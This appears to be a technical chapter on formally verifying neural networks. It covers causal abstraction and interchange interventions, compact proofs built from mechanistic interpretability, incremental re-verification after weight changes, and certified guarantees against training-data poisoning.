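Their outputs agree on all 1,000 inputs, so no ordinary test can tell them apart, but an *interchange intervention* can. It runs the network on one input, the base, but gives some neurons the values they would have on another input, the source. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 9 as the source, S in the algorithm becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. In N₁, h₁ becomes 9 and the output is also 12. In N₂, h₁ becomes 4 + 9 = 13 and the output is 13 + 2 = 15. Aligning S with h₂ instead gives an output of 9, and aligning it with both neurons gives 18, so the algorithm is wrong about N₂ under every available alignment of neurons.

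Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. When S is aligned to h₁ and all digits are equally likely, it is 100% for N₁ and 6.7% for N₂.

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment combines three operations: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. For instance, the counter's remainder map merged values.

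### Equality instead of inclusion

An over-approximation may include behaviors that the concrete system cannot produce, but an algorithm that is an exact causal abstraction of a network and shares its inputs and outputs must have the same input-output behavior as the network. A proof about the algorithm's outputs therefore also holds for the network, and any violation found in the algorithm is a real fault in the network, so there are no spurious counterexamples.

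The drawback is that the relation no longer holds if there is a single exception. Suppose N₁ had a flaw that made it output 28 for 9, 9, 9. An interval analysis of the flawed network would include 28, so it would correctly fail to prove that the output is at most 27. The addition algorithm never exceeds 27, so a verifier that used it as the model would prove this false property. Testing 100 random inputs would have a 90% chance of missing the flaw.

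Geiger and colleagues describe abstract interpretation as a special case of their theory, in which each abstract variable corresponds to a single concrete one. The comparison is helpful, but their condition requires the abstract and concrete results to be equal, whereas a sound analyser's result only has to include every concrete result. For example, the interval [0, 2] was a sound description of the absolute-value network's outputs, even though they filled only [0, 1].

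Exact equality is rare in practice, so they also define approximate abstraction. A researcher chooses a similarity measure, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic such as the average, which together determine a score. An earlier proposal by Beckers and colleagues instead uses the largest difference over all interventions. If that difference were proved to stay within a limit for the outputs, a verifier could use the limit as a margin in every case, like the ε between a network and its smaller replacement. An average gives no such margin, because it allows rare errors of any size.

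For large networks, researchers have so far worked mostly with the weaker relation, approximate abstraction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) holds that this is what such work aims at in practice, and describes the algorithms researchers propose as hypotheses about what the network computes. If 6,908 random interchange interventions produced no mismatch, the formula for successful trials would give 99.9% confidence that at most 0.1% of such interventions produce one. That result would apply only to the mix of base and source inputs used in the test.

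### The objection from unrestricted alignment maps

Single neurons often have no clear meaning, because a network can spread one quantity over many neurons and use one neuron for several quantities. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts a layer's values into new coordinates. They intervene on these coordinates and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search trains the map until interventions produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

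With enough freedom, the map can do the algorithm's work itself. Let N₃ be N₂ with a third hidden neuron, h₃ = ReLU(c), whose outgoing weight is 0. The network still adds a and c first, and h₃ has no effect on its output. Now choose the new coordinates

S = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, together with h₂ and h₃.

The first coordinate equals a + b. With the same base and source as before, the intervention changes S from 3 to 9. Converting back gives h₁ = 9 − 2 + 3 = 10, so the output is 10 + 2 = 12, as the algorithm predicts. The outputs match for every pair of inputs, although the network never computes a + b. The map computes that sum, using a neuron that has no effect on the network's output. Some of these interventions put the network in an impossible state. If the base is 0, 9, 0 and the source is 0, 0, 0, the map sets h₁ to −9, which no ReLU neuron can output.

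Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. If the map may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same values in any layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the neurons produces each possible output.
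4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that each layer contains enough information to identify the input, so a sufficiently complex map can look up the value of any intermediate step of any algorithm. The third means the map can then set neuron values that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The theorem doesn't apply to N₂ because its hidden layer loses information. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 give the same hidden values but different sums a + b. Adding h₃ restored the missing information.

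The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the two names appear and then uses that order to select a name.

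A non-linear map matched this algorithm perfectly to networks of every size with random weights. It also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the fully trained networks with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which had never learned the task. The largest network began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy from the start. In a separate experiment on a small network that compares pairs of inputs, complex maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy before any training. However, an algorithm that copies the first input and then computes the answer directly stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments indicated that the cause was a map with too little capacity.

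These results count against using an alignment as a model for verification. An engineer who took the name-selecting algorithm as a model of the 31-million-parameter network would predict correct answers where the network gives wrong ones. The engineer could expose this error simply by using the same input as both base and source. Geiger and colleagues point out that the intervention then changes nothing, so interchange accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. The theorem does not help a verifier either, because its fifth assumption includes the agreement between network and task that the verifier was supposed to establish.

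### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps. The original version of distributed alignment search used orthogonal maps, which rotate or reflect the coordinates without stretching them. This restriction would exclude the map for N₃. An intervention through an orthogonal map can affect the output only through the part of the output weight vector (1, 1, 0) that lies along the chosen coordinates. That part has length at most √2, the length of the full vector, but replacing a + b correctly would require the weights (1, 1, −1), which have length √3.

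In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps followed the network's own performance during training more closely than that of complex maps. Because of this, Sutter and colleagues lean towards the view that networks encode such information linearly, but they admit they cannot formally justify the inference. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network, so they may learn part of the task too. Several studies have found information that networks seem to encode non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

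Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. They describe the perfect map in their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting, meaning it fits the known cases without capturing a general rule. But the maps in the main experiments worked on unseen sentences, so success on ordinary held-out data is not enough. It may be best to report the map's complexity along with its accuracy, although researchers studying simpler classifiers of neuron values debated the same trade-off for years without settling it.

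### Proofs that use an explanation

An explanation can also help a verifier without being completely right. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation to decide which calculations a proof can skip, and assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. A poor explanation therefore makes the proven result weaker but not false.

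The networks are 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random start to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Training used fewer than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, and the networks reached an average accuracy of 99.92% on the full set. Each network has a single attention head, which computes a weight for every number in the sequence, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of information about the numbers.

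Gross and colleagues worked out an explanation from the weights of one network, then confirmed it on the others. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. In the sequence 20, 17, 17, 17, the number 20 therefore receives 93% of the attention. In 20, 19, 19, 19, it receives only 53%, still more than the other three combined. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers set the part of the attention that depends on position to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

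That last test, which sets the unexplained part to zero, is typical of interpretability research. It gives evidence that the part is unimportant but does not prove it. A proof must instead assume that the part takes its most harmful possible value, which produces an over-approximation in the classical sense.

Each proof consists of a theorem about a program and a record of running that program on a particular network. The theorem states that the program, given the weights of any such network, outputs a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record.

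The longest proof runs the network on every sequence and needs no explanation. A much shorter one uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. Roughly, a wrong answer is most likely when all the distracting numbers are replaced by the most distracting one. To show that the network answers 50 for the sequence 50, 20, 30, 10, the proof therefore only needs to check sequences such as 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10, which keep the largest and the last number but contain at most one other. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and the program can reuse many intermediate results.

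The shortest proofs avoid even these triples. They use the whole explanation, for instance by treating all numbers well below the largest as equally harmful.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
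| The same, without keeping track of shared variables | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ for the same reason that using intervals produced a false alarm for the absolute-value network. A proof that takes the worst case of each term separately may use different values of the same variable in two terms. Before taking worst cases, Gross and colleagues move the average effect of the shared variable from one term to the other, which removes most of the error and doubles the proved accuracy.

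### Small errors in the explanation

Across the paper's 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally give weaker results. Among short proofs of the same kind, the result improves when the explanation fits the network better. In these networks, one pattern accounts for most of the attention and is on average about 620 times as strong as the next. The more this pattern dominated a network, the higher the accuracy that a proof based on it alone could establish. For one group of strategies, this dominance explained 41% of the variation between networks, so other factors matter too.

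The leftover parts cause the most trouble. A path that bypasses the attention head contributes very little to the network's answers, but bounding its leftovers crudely reduced the proved accuracy to 0.0003%, compared with 63.3% for a more careful bound. Errors also compound when a proof approximates several tables of weights in a row. If 100 independent errors are each +0.01 or −0.01, their sum is typically about 0.1 in size, because most of them cancel. A proof that cannot show why they cancel must allow for a sum of 1. Gross and colleagues call this the main obstacle to short proofs, and suspect that in many cases no brief explanation exists for why the errors stay small.

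Their method extends to longer sequences. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, exhaustive checking is infeasible because it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The proof based on three different numbers took under two minutes and established an average accuracy of 88.4%. This is the strongest evidence that an explanation can make a proof possible as well as faster.

An engineer who only wants to know the accuracy can estimate it far more easily by sampling. For a network that is right 99.92% of the time, 100,000 random sequences would usually give the figure to within 0.02 percentage points. The proofs give bounds that are certain. They also divide the inputs into groups and bound the accuracy on each, so an engineer can recompute the result for a different distribution of inputs.

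The guarantee still applies only to real-number arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave the rounding errors of actual hardware to future work. Their networks also lack the layers of ordinary neurons that full transformers contain. They announced an extension to small transformers with such layers, trained on modular addition. They consider it an open question whether the method can scale to large networks, which depends on whether interpretability scales.

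*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) names two follow-up works, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. The verifier receives the weights and the explanation, and a better explanation gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof. This also partly addresses the problem of unrestricted alignment maps, because a proof that uses a very complicated map has to include the work of computing it, which counts against the explanation. The bounds that *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* gave for the much larger GPT-2 in 2026 lack the soundness of these proofs.

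### Replacing the network with a program

If an explanation is complete enough to run, an engineer can deploy it and discard the network. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 to replace networks with verified code in this way. Training would discover an algorithm, and a verifier would then examine ordinary program text, for which classical methods exist. For the three digits, the program would be a single line, a + b + c, and the proof that its output is at most 27 would be immediate. No one would have to prove that the program matches the network, because the network would no longer be used. Errors that only the network made would also disappear.

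In 2024, Michaud and colleagues automated the extraction of programs from networks for small algorithmic tasks. According to Gross and colleagues, Michaud's team used techniques inspired by mechanistic interpretability to turn recurrent networks with a two-dimensional state into programs. Unlike learning automata from behaviour alone, this extraction uses the network's internals. The work is evidence that extraction can succeed when the learned algorithm is short. Because a two-dimensional state is tiny, the work is not evidence that a large network contains a short algorithm.

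If the network stays in use and the program serves only as its model, the engineer again needs a relation between the two. The same explanation can therefore support very different claims, depending on its relation to the deployed system.

| Explanation and its use | Connection to the deployed system | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reason supplied with a prediction | None until someone checks it | A hypothesis |
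| Algorithm with a high interchange accuracy | Interventions on sample inputs | A statistical claim about similar interventions |
| Algorithm proved to be an exact causal abstraction | Equality under every matching intervention | Any property of the outputs |
| Explanation used in a compact proof | Calculation from the weights, with the worst case for the rest | A lower limit on accuracy, in exact arithmetic |
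| Extracted program, used as a model of the network | Tests, or a proof that the outputs agree | As strong as that evidence |
| Extracted program, deployed in place of the network | The program is the system | Any property proved of the program |

A compact proof also needs a formal measure of the right answer. This measure can be written in one line for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but pedestrian detection has no such specification. A detector extracted from a network's weights would have the same problem, and its text might be as long and as hard to abstract as the weights themselves.

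## Modelling a component that goes on changing

Engineers often change a network after they have verified it. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual reasons: compressing the network to make it faster, fine-tuning it (continuing its training on new data), repairing wrong answers, and adapting it to another task. A component that learns online changes its own weights during use. A network can also behave differently with the same weights, because it receives new inputs or because a program has stored new text for it to process. How far an earlier proof still applies depends on which of these changes has happened.

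### Weights, inputs and memory

A proof computed from a network's weights is about the function those weights define, and changing the weights changes that function. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's small network, for example, y₁ is at most 4 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning raises the weight 3 in the third line to 3.1, y₁ reaches 4.1 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the property no longer holds. The property that y₁ is at least as large as y₂ still holds after the same change, because its proof did not use that weight. Changing a weight therefore invalidates every proof that used it, although the property proved may still hold.

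Such a proof stays valid when the inputs change. If a verifier has shown that a network recognises every image within a small distance of a certain photograph, that result still holds when the car moves to a country with different road signs. But the camera may now deliver images outside every region covered by a proof. Statistical claims are more fragile, because a change in the distribution of inputs can make them false.

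A language-model agent may answer the same request differently after someone edits its instructions or a program adds notes to its memory. If c is this stored text and x is the request, the fixed network computes f(c, x). A proof for every c in some set still holds when c changes within that set. A proof for a single c covers one function of x, and changing c gives a different function, as changing the weights would. Memory may also violate Wang and Sun's statistical assumption that separate runs are independent, if an agent reads notes from earlier runs.

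| What changes | Proof about every input in a region | Statistical claim based on past tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Lost, unless it never used the changed weights or left a margin for the change | Lost, because the tests were of another function |
| Inputs only | Still true, but the new inputs may lie outside the region | Unreliable if the distribution has changed |
| Context or memory | Still true if the region included the new context | Limited to contexts like those in the tests |

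One could also model an online learner as a fixed program whose state includes its weights, with the training rule determining the next state. Classical verification applies to such a program in principle, but the state has a variable for every weight in the network. Seshia and colleagues called in 2016 for verification that accounts for future changes in the learner, and later added the option of verifying again as the changes occur.

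### Reusing an earlier proof

Verifying again takes less computation if the verifier can reuse some of its earlier work. The simplest case is a fixed network and a new image. Suppose the verifier has shown that whenever the values of the third-layer neurons are in a certain set, the remaining layers give the right answer. It can store this set as a template and skip the remaining layers for any other image whose third-layer bounds fall inside it.

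Looking for a matching template also takes time. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) presents FastCert, which chooses the layers and the number of templates automatically and uses none where they are unlikely to help. FastCert was on average 1.3 times as fast as an existing template method. In the configurations where templates worked well, it was only 1.13 times as fast on average, which suggests that much of the benefit came from cases in which the older method wasted effort. Compared with using no templates, the paper reports speed-ups of up to 2.10 times on networks for handwritten digits and 1.86 times on networks for CIFAR-10 photographs.

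*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also keeps the network fixed but changes the property or the permitted inputs. The method stores conflicts, which are combinations of case splits that an earlier search has ruled out. A combination that is impossible in a region is also impossible in any part of that region, but it may become possible if the region grows.

Changing the weights changes the layers after a template, so the template needs a new check, but that one check can still apply to many images. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) use this idea in FANC, a tool they present in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*. They tested it on networks they had compressed by pruning or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. The properties concerned small patches stuck onto an image, changes to a few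 pixels, rotation and brightening. FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as the verifier DeepZ.

FANC works with verifiers that only calculate bounds. The 2023 tool, IVAN, works with verifiers that use branch and bound, whose splits form a tree. The root represents the whole input region, each split creates a branch for each sign of a neuron's sum, and the verifier proves the property separately at every leaf.

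IVAN keeps this tree when the weights change. It calculates new bounds directly at the old end points, skipping the coarser attempts that failed the first time. In an example with four ReLU neurons, the original proof needed nine bound calculations. After the weights change, starting from scratch needs nine again, while starting from the old end points needs five. IVAN also drops splits that hardly improved the bounds, which reduces the number to three.

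The new proof is sound however much the weights have changed. Every neuron's sum is either negative or not, so the tree's end points always cover the whole region, and IVAN checks each of them with the new weights. If a check fails, IVAN splits that end point further. An unsuitable old tree only makes verification slower.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks with 512 to 9,508 neurons. They rounded the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit whole numbers, and in a separate stress test they changed every weight at random. The table shows IVAN's speedup over a fresh start, where a value below 1 means IVAN was slower.

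| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Random change of 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, basic | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Reuse helps most with small changes and hard properties. In the best single case, the time fell from 75.54 seconds to 1.73, a factor of 43. For ACAS Xu networks with 16-bit weights, the properties that needed many splits took 32 seconds in total instead of 305. But after a random change of 10%, reusing the old tree slowed verification for four of the five networks. The tests used verifiers from before 2023, so the gain over the current competition winner may be different.

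Incremental verification has been more successful with ordinary programs, where it now works at industrial scale. Ugare and colleagues explain that a typical revision changes a small part of a program's text, so a verifier can keep its results for the rest. An update to a network usually changes weights in many layers at once. One advantage of networks is that new weights leave the order of operations unchanged.

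### Changes that the design lists

Some classical systems also change while they run. A controller may switch to an emergency mode, or a program may replace some of its own instructions. The verifier can include these changes in the model if the design lists them. With three modes, for instance, the verifier adds a variable with three values, which at most triples the number of states.

The counter program shows how an abstraction can cover many changes at once. Suppose an update may set its step to 4, 8 or 12. Adding any of these leaves the remainder modulo 4 unchanged, so the earlier proof that y is always even covers all three versions, in any order. If a training program chose the step, it might choose 6, and y would be 3, an odd number, after the first turn.

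To cover future changes, an engineer has to calculate which weights training may produce, using the training rule and what the data may contain, because nobody writes a list of those weights.

### Bounding the result of training

An average is the simplest quantity a program can learn from data. If someone alters five of 100 values that must lie between 0 and 1, each alteration changes the sum by at most 1, so the average moves by at most 5/100 = 0.05. This bound holds for any five values and any allowed alterations, so no one has to check the possibilities one by one.

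*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) extends this reasoning to neural networks with a method called Abstract Gradient Training. The method mainly addresses poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates training examples. It encloses every set of weights that training could reach if up to k examples were different in each batch (the group of examples used for one training step). Trying every possibility is infeasible, since there are about 2 × 10^15 ways to choose five examples from 3,000.

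Ordinary training starts from known weights and repeats the step

w ← w − αg,

where α is the learning rate and g is the average gradient, which measures how fast the error on the batch rises as w rises. Abstract Gradient Training replaces each weight with an interval [w_L, w_U], which at the start contains only the known value. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It calculates an interval for every neuron's output on every example, for all weights within their current intervals.
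2. It works backwards through the layers to get an interval for each example's gradient.
3. It combines these into a lower limit g_L and an upper limit g_U for the average gradient, allowing for up to k altered examples.
4. It updates the weights by w_L ← w_L − αg_U and w_U ← w_U − αg_L.

After the last batch, the verifier bounds the network's outputs for all weights in the final intervals. If the property holds for all these weights, it holds for every network that training could have produced.

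The third step depends on the kind of alteration. If up to k examples may be missing, the average gradient is largest when the k smallest gradients are missing. If an attacker may shift the inputs or labels by a limited amount, the method adds the k largest effects such shifts can have. If k examples may be replaced with arbitrary ones, the new gradients could be arbitrarily large, so the training program must clip every gradient to lie between −κ and κ. The k replacements then contribute between −kκ and kκ to the sum.

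Removing examples usually gives the narrowest limits. If 50 of the 100 values in the averaging example are 0 and 50 are 1, the average is 0.5. Removing any five values keeps the average between 0.474 and 0.526, whereas replacing five can move it as far as 0.45 or 0.55.

The guarantee assumes that the altered training run starts from the same weights, processes the examples in the same order and uses the same settings, such as the learning rate. Engineers who retrain a network from scratch often choose new random starting weights and shuffle the data. The resulting network can lie outside the calculated intervals even if no example has changed.

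### Why the limits widen

The intervals can grow quickly over many steps, because the method loses track of relations between quantities. Suppose a program learns the average of the same 100 values by starting at w = 0.5 and moving halfway to the data's average m at each step:

w ← w − 0.5(w − m).

With five altered values, m lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and w always stays in that range. After one step, the interval method correctly gives 0.475 to 0.525. After two steps, the true range of w is 0.4625 to 0.5375, but the method gives 0.4375 to 0.5625. After ten steps, the true range is no wider than 0.1, while the calculated interval is about 5.7 wide and therefore useless.

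The cause is the same as in the false alarm for the absolute-value network. The formula contains w twice, and the interval calculation allows the two occurrences to have different values. Rewriting the step as 0.5w + 0.5m removes the error here, but no such simple rewriting is available for a deep network.

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) measured how much width this adds. They trained a ten-weight classifier on 128 points in a plane, in 14 batches, and allowed one wrong label. For comparison, they retrained it with each possible wrong label in turn. They also calculated the limits with exact optimisation, which keeps the relations between quantities, and with a linear approximation of it.

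| Method | Sum of the ten interval widths | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation, all 14 batches together | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Exact optimisation, one batch at a time | 198.5 | 4.8 minutes |
| Exact optimisation, five batches at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact optimisation, all 14 batches together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

For each weight, some wrong label produced the limits in the last row, so those limits cannot be narrower. Exact calculation within each batch removes less than half of the original width. Most of the remaining excess comes from describing the weights by independent intervals between batches. But the exact method took almost an hour for ten weights, so it is far from practical for an image classifier.

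The interval version produces wider intervals than necessary for two further reasons. It chooses the k most harmful examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose the same examples for all of them. It also allows k alterations in every batch, even if there are only k in the whole data set. As a result, Sosnin and colleagues often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get a meaningful guarantee. Results are also weaker for larger networks and for classifiers with many classes.

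### Guarantees for retrained networks

The interval version takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, so it can handle real data. In one experiment, a network with 50 hidden neurons predicted household electricity consumption. The limits on its error remained informative even when an attacker could alter every training example by a small amount.

A test with handwritten digits compared Abstract Gradient Training with Levine and Feizi's method, which divides the training data into many parts, trains one network on each, and takes a vote among them. One wrong label affects only one network, so it can reduce the winner's lead by at most two votes. If the winner leads by 100 votes, 49 wrong labels cannot change the result. Voting required 3,000 networks and about 20 hours, against a few seconds for Abstract Gradient Training, but it gave stronger guarantees in every case tested. Changing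 the training procedure can thus give stronger guarantees than analysing an ordinary one, much as certified training makes a network easier to bound.

Fine-tuning experiments are the most relevant to a component that changes after deployment. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network to separate normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out the rarest abnormality, drusen. They then fine-tuned its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy. An engineer could therefore promise before the update that it would not reduce the network's accuracy on these test images, as long as no more than that many labels per batch were wrong.

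The guarantee was weaker when an attacker could alter the scans themselves. Changes of more than 0.02 per pixel in about 500 scans were enough to bring the guaranteed accuracy below that of the original network. In another experiment, Sosnin and colleagues used a video with difficult lighting to fine-tune the final layers of a network that predicts steering angles. The network's error on the new video fell, but the upper limit on that error rose with the number of labels that might be wrong and the size of the possible mistakes.

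The method can also help when people ask a company to delete their data. Sosnin and colleagues suggest calculating in advance which predictions would stay the same if the company retrained the network with up to k examples removed. The company might then keep using the network until the number of requests reaches k, provided that every prediction the network gives has this guarantee.

All of these results require most of the training data to be known. For the retinal scans, the engineers have the new images and allow for mistakes in some of them. For a robot that will learn from whatever it meets next month, they have no data yet, so k would have to include every example.

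### Limiting change by design

Clipping guarantees a limit on how much a weight can change in one step, even when the data are completely unknown. If every gradient lies between −κ and κ and the learning rate is α, one step changes a weight by at most ακ. With α = 0.001 and κ = 0.1, the limit is 0.0001 per step.

A theorem by Ugare and colleagues gives a limit within which the last layer's weights can change without invalidating an existing proof, provided no other weights change. Suppose the verifier has proved that an output stays at least 0.5 below its limit and that the vector of inputs to the last layer has Euclidean length at most 10. If the vector of changes to that output's weights has length at most 0.5/10 = 0.05, the output rises by at most 0.5 and the property still holds. The theorem allows no change when the proved property has no margin, such as "y₁ is at most 4".

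The two limits can be combined. If the output has 100 weights, 50 training steps change each of them by at most 0.005, so the vector of changes has length at most 0.005 × √100 = 0.05. The old proof therefore covers 50 steps of training on any data, without another run of the verifier. After that, the engineer has to verify the network again or stop training. Fifty steps are few, and such strict clipping slows learning.

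An engineer can also keep the verified version in use while a copy continues to learn, and replace it only after the copy has passed verification. This works if verification keeps pace with learning. At 100 seconds per image, checking 1,000 images takes about 28 hours, and a 2.4-fold speed-up reduces this to just under 12. That may be fast enough for a weekly update but not for a robot that has to adapt within minutes.

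The designer of an agent can limit its memory in a similar way. If a program may store only whether the user has logged in and which of three languages to use, there are six possible contexts, and an engineer can analyse each of them. If the agent may write 1,000 characters of free text from an alphabet of 100, there are 10^2000 possible contexts, so the engineer again needs an abstraction that groups contexts whose differences do not affect the property.
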